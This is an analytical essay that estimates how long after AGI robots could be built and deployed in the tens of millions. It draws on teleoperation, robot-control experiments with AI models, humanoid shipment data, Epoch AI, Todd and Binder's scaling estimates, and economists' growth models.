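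Erdil's argument implies an order in which jobs will be automated, but not how far apart in time. Machines could replace plumbers two years after programmers, or thirty years after. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that new capabilities will spread slowly even after a breakthrough, and notes that factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity. On this view, the lag between AGI and large numbers of robots could be long even if robot hands improved suddenly.

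### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, is a rough preview of what AGI could do with the same body, because the operator supplies general intelligence. If operators could do ordinary jobs this way at a profit, robot bodies would be good enough and control would be the missing part. If they couldn't, the bodies would be at least part of the problem.

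Today's robot bodies look poor on this test. Many people around the world would steer robots for a few dollars an hour, and a company that used them in place of warehouse staff in a rich country could save a lot on wages, but hardly any companies do. Goldberg says warehouses in China and the US pay people to operate robots, but they do it to collect training data. People have long used teleoperated robots in places they can't safely go, such as the deep sea, but slow and expensive robots don't have to compete with human workers there.

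However, this test understates what AGI could do with the same robots, because operators have limited feedback and control. Holson points out that they usually can't feel force or touch, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and are precise only to perhaps one to three centimetres. An AI connected directly to the motors would avoid some of this clumsiness, but it still couldn't feel anything the hand has no sensors for.

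Operators also have to be paid. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warehouse worker costs $25 an hour, a robot costs $5 an hour including repairs, and its operator costs another $5. If the robot takes four hours to do what the worker does in one, the job costs $40 with the robot and $25 with the worker. If an AI that costs 50 cents an hour replaces the operator, the robot does the job for $22. A robot body that fails the test with human operators could therefore pass it with AGI. If the robot took eight hours, the job would cost $44 even with the AI, so better control would also have to make the robot faster.

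Demonstrations by remote operators are more encouraging about robots' physical abilities than about their commercial value. An operator with a virtual-reality headset has steered Neo, a $20,000 humanoid made by 1X, through loading a dishwasher, fetching a bottle from a fridge and folding laundry. Neo was slow, but the same hardware does much less on its own. The hardware can do at least this much, and a better controller could do more. The demonstration provides no evidence about digging, lifting heavy loads or lasting for years, and durability was Lee's main concern about humanoids.

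### AI models at the controls

Another approach is to connect today's most general AI models to robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with the company's own models and several from competitors, mostly in simulation. In the most direct kind of control, the model set the forces in a robot's joints or moved the hand of an arm step by step. In others, it wrote a program to control the robot, trained a controller by trial and error, or gave instructions to an already trained controller.

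Models tried to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by controlling a robot arm directly. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and several models never succeeded. Newer models got further before failing, though, and were better at reaching for an object and gripping it. When Mythos Preview could move a cursor over the camera picture to find out what was at a point and how far away it was, its success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be judging where things are, which a simple tool can improve.

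Pretrained controllers helped much more. Models did far better when supervising a robot foundation model called MolmoAct than when working alone, but every model did worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct's good suggestions too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. So a general model already helped with new tasks, which are the hardest for robots, even though it made performance worse on familiar ones.

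Speed is a more basic obstacle for robots with legs. Keeping a walking robot upright would require about 83 decisions a second, and the models made only 0.2 to 0.4, a few hundred times too few. The researchers paused the simulation while a model computed each decision, but even then no model got a humanoid to stand up from the ground. Extra thinking time rarely helped, and it made results worse on some tasks.

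These results are evidence against the idea that smarter general models automatically become good at controlling robots. But they are a poor guide to AGI, which by definition could do all remote work, including much that needs spatial judgement and quick reactions. A practical robot would probably use a small, fast model to move the joints and a large, slow one to decide what to do, as some companies' robots already do. This would remove most of the speed problem. The lag after AGI would then depend heavily on whether AGI could train good small controllers for new robot bodies, which Berman and colleagues found newer models do better than older ones.

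### How much work needs hands

Not all physical industry requires dexterity. An economy that existed only to build more robots, chips, power stations and factories could, like Cotra's self-sufficient AI, do without many service jobs. The US government's O*NET database divides occupations into work activities. Counting the people who do each one gives a rough breakdown of the labour in the industries such an economy would need.

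| Kind of work | Share of labour | How it could be automated after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work no longer needed | Over half | AI does the records, planning and coordination |
| Operating machines such as cranes and trucks | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI in the driver's place |
| Perception, such as reading gauges and checking parts | 8% | Fixed sensors, or cheap drones that carry them |
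| Manual work | 33% | Robots with arms |

About half of manual work happens in factories, where owners can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work, such as construction, and the remaining 18% is installation, maintenance and repair. Manual work is 33% of all labour, so these categories make up about 17%, 11% and 6% of the total. The shares are approximate because the categories depend on someone's judgement about what each activity requires.

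This breakdown makes Brooks's argument less important for industry than for humanoids. He may well be right that no robot hand comes close to a human one, but a lot of manual work doesn't need such a hand. People wearing mittens can still do most things, only slowly. People farm, weld and work on building sites with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. A robot also doesn't need fingers to hold a welding torch, because engineers can bolt the torch to its arm. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a badly started screw by its resistance.

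Brooks would probably accept much of this, since he objects to the claim that humanoids can take over existing jobs with no changes. The disagreement is then about how long the changes would take. Factory owners would have to redesign their production lines, and equipment makers would have to replace parts designed for human fingers. An AGI could do the design work, but somebody would still have to build and install the new equipment, which would take longer in an existing plant than in a new one.

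Floppy materials are the main exception inside factories. People still assemble most of the bundles of wires that go into cars and other machines, because cables bend unpredictably and each version is a little different. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, has deployed humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, and says they work at human speed with 99% reliability. But Rivière and Denain rate cabling inside a PC as a task where robots have significant limits in the lab, because they have to work in a cramped case where they can't see well.

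Repair is harder still, because breakdowns don't follow a routine and a mechanic often has to reach around obstructions. AGI would help most with diagnosing the fault. The robot would still have to reach the fault and fix it, sometimes by feel, behind a panel where no camera fits. Touch probably matters most, and Brooks's objections are probably strongest, for connectors behind flanges and bolts inside cabinets.

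Engineers could avoid some of this work. Airlines and data centres already replace a faulty module and repair it later on a bench, and robots could do the same if new equipment had connectors that a machine can line up. This would help least with the huge stock of older equipment. Construction is also uncertain. Most of the remaining manual work looks coarse and heavy, which suits machines, but that is a general impression, not based on checking each task. There is little hardware to judge, because nobody has had much reason to build a general construction robot without software that could run it.

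If robots couldn't do a few percent of tasks, people could do them during the build-up. If robots cut the labour needed on a building site to a tenth, the existing workforce could build ten times as much, and people who had lost desk jobs could join in. If robots did only half of the work, the same workforce could build only twice as much. Reliability therefore matters more than whether robots can do every task. The wait for a robot worth mass-producing would probably be long if AGI-controlled machines kept breaking down or needing help with ordinary tasks, but not if they only struggled with unusual tasks such as handling cables in the dark.

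## How fast robots could be built and put to work

If someone has already built the first robot worth mass-producing (*R*), the remaining lag is the time until tens of millions are at work (*M*). Companies already make humanoids by the tens of thousands, so production wouldn't start from zero.

### How many humanoids companies make now

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in 2025 range from about 13,000 to about 18,000. The low figure comes from the research firm Omdia, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a middle figure. The high figure is calculated from a report by the news agency Xinhua that Chinese makers shipped 14,400, about 80% of the world's total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms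 including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Even the totals for single companies vary. Omdia credited Unitree, one of the two largest makers, with 4,200 robots. Unitree says it delivered more than 5,500 in 2025 and built more than 6,500, according to Shen (2026), *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company reported selling 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), so it must have sold nearly all of them in 2025.

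American companies ship far fewer humanoid robots than Unitree. Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics shipped 150 each in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026). Tesla had planned to produce 5,000 in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Omdia may have missed robots that Tesla kept for itself, but the gap is so large that makers' targets look like a poor guide to output.

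Humanoid robot shipments roughly tripled in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. The firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), and expects more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted fewer in the first half, 19,100, but forecasts more for the year, about 60,000, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

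Far fewer humanoids do ordinary paid work. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That makes about 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses, and ITHome reports that these customers were still mostly testing whether the idea works. Recent growth has come from robots that greet, guide and entertain visitors. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 of them in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. Some humanoids do more routine jobs, for example in pharmacies where the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved from a trial to daily operation.

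Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial customers. This seems to contradict Counterpoint, but a theme park is a commercial customer, so the two firms may be classifying the same robots differently. For 2025, La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) gives about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional service use, less than half of most estimates of total shipments. The article also explains that most of the 400,000 robots Toyota plans to add are conventional factory equipment, not humanoids as Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports.

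Counterpoint's forecast for 2027 also shows how far sales of humanoids have outpaced their useful work. The firm predicted that companies would have installed more than 100,000 humanoids in total by then, which looks on track. It also predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's robots, but for that to happen their share would have to quadruple from its level in the first half of 2026.

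### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Rivière and Denain, who graded the 14 robot tasks, also wrote Epoch AI's study of how quickly robot production could grow. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, that customers then want as many as factories can make, and that money is no constraint. They leave out robots helping to build more robots, and assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything. Their figures are therefore a rough guide to how fast production could grow without help from AGI.

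| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million the central estimate |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | None given |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, judging only by past surges in demand |
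| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so making tens of millions of robots a year doesn't amount to mass deployment if each can do only one job.

Epoch AI doubts that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months, because growth is easy to sustain when output is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If the trend did continue, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Rivière and Denain assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making 200,000 humanoids a year. The 2026 shipments are roughly on course for that.

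For the next stage, the longer estimates use the past surges in demand mentioned earlier. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, a speed-up of 2.2 times. The speed-up was 1.7 times for American tanks and 1.4 times for Soviet ones. The estimates multiply the present yearly growth in robots by these factors. For wheeled robots, for instance, growth is now about 1.22-fold a year, so it would rise to between 1.7- and 2.7-fold.

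The range depends on which cases count as comparable. American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry still took four years. Growth in world output of small drones steered through an onboard camera rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Including both would widen the range at each end. Epoch AI isn't sure whether its cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots, because robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks, but no wartime government would be ordering companies to make them.

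The surges suggest 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's final estimate is lower because it also accounts for factories and parts.

#### Factories

Tesla built its Shanghai factory and started trial production within eight months of breaking ground. Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. Converting an existing car plant takes about 6 to 10 months in the US. Ford, for example, converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Such conversions are the best support so far for the rapid ones in *AI 2027*, although Ford was switching from one kind of vehicle to another, with suppliers that already had experience in the industry.

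Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It bases this on Agility's factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. It assumes the factory can reach 60% of that target, which would make it about as productive per square foot as a car plant. But the factory currently makes only about 150 to 500 robots a year. If robot factories made only a tenth as many robots per square foot as Epoch AI assumes, the industry would need about 200 such plants.

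Finding workers is less of a problem. Epoch AI expects these factories to need between 40,000 and 120,000 people. Agility plans to have 500 staff, and at that ratio the factories would need nearly 800,000. Even that is small compared with the number of people who would be looking for work if AGI had just taken over most desk jobs.

#### Gearboxes

Most parts of a robot are plentiful. Factories make seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, small gearboxes that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The simplest design in Epoch AI's parts list uses six of the planetary type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, so the present limit is

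3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

if no other industry got any. Sensors for measuring force and joint position would become the limit at about 1.25 million.

Suppliers of robot parts could expand without building anything as demanding as a chip factory, because they work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI expects output of reducers to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks 10 to 30 times today's output is plausible after a surge in demand. The larger increase would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

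Robots with better hands would need more reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if the whole industry used similar hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. The same supply would then be enough for at most 1.7 to 5 million robots a year. Epoch AI says that output above 15 million would probably require simple robots without dexterous hands. So Lee can't expect robots with human-like hands to multiply as fast as the simpler ones in Epoch AI's highest estimates.

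#### What this implies for the lag

Epoch AI estimates annual output, from which a lag can be calculated. If output grew steadily to 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, total production would pass 20 million between late 2031 and late 2032, four to five years after the robots became capable. With the cautious estimate of 1.5 to 3 million a year, reaching that total would take five to just over six years.

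These estimates support a short lag, or one slightly above five years, only when the lag is counted from *R*. If hands and durability take six years of work after AGI, the same figures give a lag of ten years or more. Four-legged robots and robot arms would add to the total if they could do general work. Production of arms has grown slowly for decades, but Epoch AI expects production of established types to double every 10 to 16 months after a surge. At that rate, factories would make 3 to 8 million arms a year by the end of 2030.

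### What each growth rate would mean

The simplest way to check a forecast is to work out how fast output would have to grow to meet it. This table shows how many years it would take to reach 10 million humanoids a year, starting either from the 50,000 or so that companies are shipping in 2026 or from the roughly 9,000 of those that would go to factories and warehouses if their share of shipments stayed the same as in the first half of the year.

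| Yearly growth | From 50,000 a year | From 9,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 7.6 years | 10.1 years |
| Triples | 4.8 years | 6.4 years |
| Grows tenfold | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |

The second column is probably too pessimistic, because a factory that makes dancing robots could switch to useful ones. By the time annual output reached 10 million robots, the total made would be about 20 million if output had doubled each year and 11 million if it had grown tenfold each year. If output doubled every year from now, mass deployment would take roughly eight years.

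Humanoid output has tripled in the past year, but from a tiny base and with little demand for humanoids to do useful work. Professional forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts that more than 510,000 humanoids will ship in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million. Starting from 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow about 75% a year to reach those totals. Both forecasts would put mass deployment well into the 2030s, but the analysts probably don't assume a robot that can do most manual jobs.

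Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years covers the time from a prototype as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion robots. If production started at 50,000 robots a year, output would have to double every year to produce 100 million in ten years, and grow about 2.6-fold every year to produce a billion. Over 20 years, it would have to grow 37% a year for 100 million robots and 56% for a billion. If a new design started at 1,000 a year, output would have to triple every year to produce 100 million in ten years, or grow 70% a year to do so in 20.

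The fast end of Lee's range is therefore close to what Epoch AI expects after a surge in demand. Extending Epoch AI's plausible figures at one doubling a year gives 100 million robots after six or seven years and a billion after nine or ten. The slow end is slower than the market forecasts, which assume no breakthrough. For robots to spread that slowly, something other than factory capacity would have to hold back sales, such as robots breaking too often or customers not wanting them, which are Lee's main reasons for expecting a slow spread.

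None of these figures allows for robots wearing out. If each robot lasted three years, keeping a billion at work would take 330 million new ones a year, nearly four times the car industry's current output. Factories making 10 million robots a year could keep 30 million at work if each lasted three years, but only 10 million if each lasted one.

### Todd's car factories

Much faster growth is possible if the world's car industry changes over to robots. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), estimates how many it could make by weight. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kilograms each. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if the conversion wastes half of the capacity, the same factories could make

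(90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5) ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion a year and thinks the industry might get there in under five years. He starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year, so output would have to grow tenfold every year. None of the surges that Epoch AI studied was half as fast. He calculates that without car factories, output doubling every year would take 17 years to reach a billion. Mass deployment is a much lower target and would take only about ten years at that rate.

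Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A billion robots with six planetary reducers each would need six billion reducers, 2,000 times the world's current output, and car plants don't have that many to spare. Todd raised a similar possibility, that a particular type of sensor might become the bottleneck, and asked people who know about manufacturing for advice.

His argument about demand is stronger. Costs in many industries fall by about 20% with each doubling of production. Ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about

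$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $11,000.

A robot bought for about $10,000 that worked day and night for three years would cost roughly 40 cents an hour, plus about the same for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. The AI might cost $10 an hour at first but would soon be much cheaper. If a robot at these costs could replace a worker, many companies would want one.

Todd also guesses that superintelligence could make the ramp 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Daniel Kokotajlo goes further and guesses that factories would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Both guesses apply to AI that is much better than people at engineering, which AGI in the sense used here might not be.

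### Binder's economy of robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, approaches the same question using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, he assumes that robots and AI can replace all workers but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. He then calculates the fastest way to turn today's US economy into one that mostly builds machines, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

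In the model, the number of robots starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run day and night. The robots cost $30,000 each and are a small part of the whole build-out. Electricity is much harder to expand. Doubling the output of utilities takes 2.4 years in the fastest case and more than four years if companies use their equipment only as much as they do now.

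These times assume that new factories start work as soon as somebody pays for them. Binder thinks that an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic once robots do the building, and that it would lengthen the first doubling of electricity from 2.4 years to about four. He also notes that the first robot factories would take extra time to open, so robots would probably arrive somewhat later than in the model. But companies would have started automating before AGI arrived.

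Binder's figures are close to Epoch AI's, which he uses as a check. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two started from different evidence, one from parts and factories and the other from the structure of the economy. But his starting point is later, when AI can do all the work and the designs for the machines already exist. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* treats those designs as a separate problem and concludes that AGI would probably solve it.

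The model assumes an ideal planner who always invests in whatever makes the economy grow fastest. In the fastest case, the share of output invested exceeds 60% within two years and approaches 90% after four, compared with about 18% in the US today. When Binder lowers the share to 30%, electricity takes 3.8 years to double instead of 2.4. Hesitant investors would therefore slow growth, though perhaps less than one might expect.

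A simpler version of the model explains why. Suppose that investors put a fraction *s* of the economy's output into a separate sector staffed entirely by machines, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If the whole economy needs κ dollars of capital to produce one dollar a year, the machine sector will match the old economy after

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *g*κ/*s*) years.

The share of output invested, *s*, has little effect on the estimate because it is inside a logarithm. Binder calculates about five years if investors put in 13% of output and about twelve if they put in 0.1%. These estimates hold only if the machine sector can make everything it needs, including the machines that repair it.

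Existing factories matter less for Binder than for Todd. When Binder lets the planner in his model scrap buildings and machines and reuse the parts, electricity growth speeds up by a few months at most, because people are still using most of them. Converted car plants could still help make the first few million robots, when the industry is tiny, but they aren't enough to transform a whole economy quickly.

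In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder explains why he expects investors to fund robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers, and prices of physical goods would rise for a while. A person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), replied that Binder's analysis shows that fast growth is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because the model finds a fast path that the economy could physically take but doesn't show that companies and governments would take it.

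### After the robot works

Autonomous taxis are probably the best test of how fast a robot spreads once it works. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* says that its taxis now run in more than ten US cities and have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres. But most taxis still have human drivers, and Lee attributes this to car production and approvals.

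Binder attributes the delay to software instead. Waymo has to map each new city and write custom software for it, but he thinks a system with human-level intelligence wouldn't need either. If he is right, AGI would remove this cause of the delay but not Lee's two. His point is reasonable, since people can drive in a new city without a special map, but Waymo would still need cars, depots and permission.

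Lee also cites delivery robots, such as the small ones Starship sends along pavements. They seemed promising when he first wrote about them, but the business turned out not to be very profitable. AI labour wouldn't help much with that, because a robot that saves little money on each delivery needs to get cheaper or do more, and better software only helps if software is what limits the robot.

Robots have spread faster inside buildings that one company controls. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, many of them moving freely among workers. It didn't need to persuade a city council or redesign a street, and it could adapt each warehouse to the robots. Most early buyers of general robots would probably be factories and warehouses, so Amazon may be a better guide than Waymo to how fast the first tens of millions could be deployed, although its robots do a simple job.

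Ordinary factory arms have spread slowly even in buildings like these. Setting one up can cost several times as much as the arm, because engineers have to plan every movement for each task. AGI could do this engineering, and redo it when the product changed, which should shorten the delay a great deal. It might also raise demand for arms long before anybody perfected a humanoid, which would bring mass deployment forward if arms could move between jobs.

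#### Regulation

At least 26 standards govern how companies may use industrial robots around people, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*. AI could read them all, draft the applications and simulate accidents, but it couldn't shorten the time a regulator wants to spend watching the robots work unless the company ran more robots at once. A thousand robots collect a thousand years of experience in a year, which helps in finding rare accidents but is less useful for finding parts that fail after three years.

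Binder thinks regulation will slow deployment but probably couldn't stop it. If one US state restricts robots, companies can build in a neighboring one, and a country that refused robots would fall behind the others. That argument is strong for robot factories and mines, whose products can be shipped, but weaker for building sites, hospitals and homes, because that work has to be done where the rules apply.

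He also says that a few years of diffusion are "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair point about the date of mass deployment, but not about the lag between AGI and mass deployment. Three years of permits and pilot projects would lengthen a five-year lag to eight years, whenever AGI arrives.

#### Repair

Repair is the delay that AI labour would probably shorten least. Todd assumes that maintenance costs about a third of a robot's price each year, and Lee suspects that early robots will need far more. If, for illustration, fifty million robots each needed a two-hour repair once a month, the work would take about 670,000 full-time mechanics. Weekly repairs would take nearly three million. Finding that many mechanics might be possible, because AI could diagnose faults and talk inexperienced people through repairs. Robots could do some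 of the work themselves, but Binder regards maintenance and repair as the hardest physical jobs to automate.

Better designs would solve more of the problem than extra mechanics, but engineers can only find out how long a joint lasts by wearing it out. A joint meant to last five years at 4,000 hours a year needs 20,000 hours of testing, which takes two years and three months nonstop. Engineers can speed this up with heavier loads and higher temperatures, and AI could run many tests at once and learn more from each failure. But if the first two designs failed late in their tests, robot makers would have lost four years or more, or sold millions of robots that needed new joints.

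## Economists' models of physical work when thinking is cheap

Factories, parts and repairs limit how many robots companies could put to work. Demand for them depends on what physical work is worth once thinking is cheap, which several economists have modeled. Most of the models give conditions rather than dates. For example, growth stays modest if physical tasks remain hard to automate and accelerates sharply if machines can do everything. Only one model produces a figure that looks like a long lag, and its arithmetic is wrong.

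### What unlimited thinking is worth

Many of these models use some version of the same formula:

*Y* = (*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*P*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

*Y* is the economy's output. *C* is cognitive input, meaning the thinking done by people and AI, and *P* is physical input, meaning the physical work done by people, robots and other machines. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much cognitive input matters compared with physical input. The exponent *r* sets how easily one can replace the other. If *r* is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and enough thinking could make up for any shortage of physical work. If *r* is below zero, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. Instead of *r*, economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*), which is below 1 for complements.

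Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *r* is −1, and both inputs start at 1. Output is then

*Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*) = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

If AI makes cognitive input ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times its original level. A hundredfold increase brings it to 1.98, and unlimited cognitive input brings it only to 2, because physical work still limits output.

With the same numbers, the value of an extra unit of physical input rises from 0.5 to 2 as thinking becomes unlimited, so the owner of a working robot earns four times as much from it. When *C* is ten times its starting level, all cognitive work together earns about 0.17, a third of what it earned at the start. This is a problem for Erdil's revenue extrapolation, because AI companies could do all the world's remote work and still collect much less than remote workers earn now.

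The result depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were −2, unlimited thinking would raise output by only 41%, and if it were above zero, output would have no limit. Nobody has measured *r* for an economy with AGI, so economists use estimates from studies of how firms combined workers and machines in the past, when the machines couldn't think.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti of Stanford apply this idea to a long list of tasks instead of two inputs. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and the economy needs all of them, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. Their model has no separate category for physical work, and tasks differ only in how good machines are at them. But several of the jobs they expect people to keep for decades involve physical work, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient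 with dementia through a confused night.

Jones and Tonetti consider a thought experiment in which AI does all cognitive tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. Those tasks account for about a third of GDP. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They calculate that GDP would rise by only 18% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, by 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple if it is 0.75.

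They also run two simulations in which automation helps people produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one, machines go on improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.

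Neither simulation includes a date when AGI arrives, so neither gives a lag between AGI and large-scale robot deployment. Incomes in the simulations become infinite only when machines take over the last weak links, and fifty million robots could be at work long before that. The slower simulation extrapolates from decades without AGI, which comes close to assuming that AGI won't matter much. Both rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

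Others accept the weak-links argument but expect machines to remove the weak links sooner. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects earlier automation and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The reply gives 13% for Jones's fastest scenario in that year, so that figure seems to have changed between versions. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists take weak links much more seriously.

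The speed of automation matters as much as the bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. They consider slow automation one of the better objections to explosive growth, but think it unlikely to prevent such growth. Slow automation would require a large gap in computing or data between AI that starts to speed up the economy and AI that can do everything. The shortage of robot data that Goldberg describes could be such a gap.

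### A separate sector for bodies

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, do give physical work its own sector, separate from the intelligence sector. They use the formula above, but each sector has its own machines, and workers can move between sectors. A job counts as physical if somebody has to be there in person, so surgery and classroom teaching count even though they also require a lot of thought. AI replaces people easily in the intelligence sector, but machines replace them much less easily in the physical one. For example, AI might write perfect teaching materials, but a school would still need teachers and classrooms. Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, call this limit "intelligence saturation".

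In the baseline simulation, automation first raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, then lowers them as desk workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages instead keep rising, then level off some time after AI has replaced the last desk worker.

Kording and Marinescu give no date for capable robots. They treat everything except AI as practically standing still because it grows so much more slowly than AI. US capital input grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. They also say that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year, though the source for those prices dates from 2021, so the last few years must be a forecast. These rates describe the past reasonably well, but assuming that robots will keep improving at the old rate means assuming a long lag, and AGI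 could do the programming that has made factory arms slow to spread.

Their evidence for saturation has a similar limit. They cite gifted children who grew up to be only moderately successful, and falling productivity in scientific research. These are reasons to think extra intelligence achieves less and less when bodies and equipment stay the same, but they aren't evidence of how quickly investors would add more bodies.

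### Models that treat all work alike

Other economists don't distinguish physical from mental work. Kording and Marinescu describe a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which tasks differ in complexity but the same rules for replacing workers with machines apply to all of them, including plumbing and accountancy. Such a model can't give a separate date for robots unless someone specifies how complex physical tasks such as plumbing are.

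Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic simulation that anyone can adjust online, has the same feature. The computing power used to train AI determines what share of tasks it can do, and the computing power used to run it determines how many "digital workers" do them. The model treats buildings and machines as one general stock that all work shares, so a digital worker laying bricks needs computer chips but no robot.

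*GATE* does make it expensive to add to that stock in a hurry. Expanding a stock *K* by an amount *I* in a year costs

*I* + *kI*²/(2*K*),

where *k* is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious extra cost. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is two years and the stock is worth $100 trillion. Adding $50 trillion in a year would cost $75 trillion, but adding $1 trillion would cost only $1.01 trillion. A trillion dollars' worth of robots would therefore cost almost nothing extra in *GATE*, although the real robot industry would have to grow enormously to make them.

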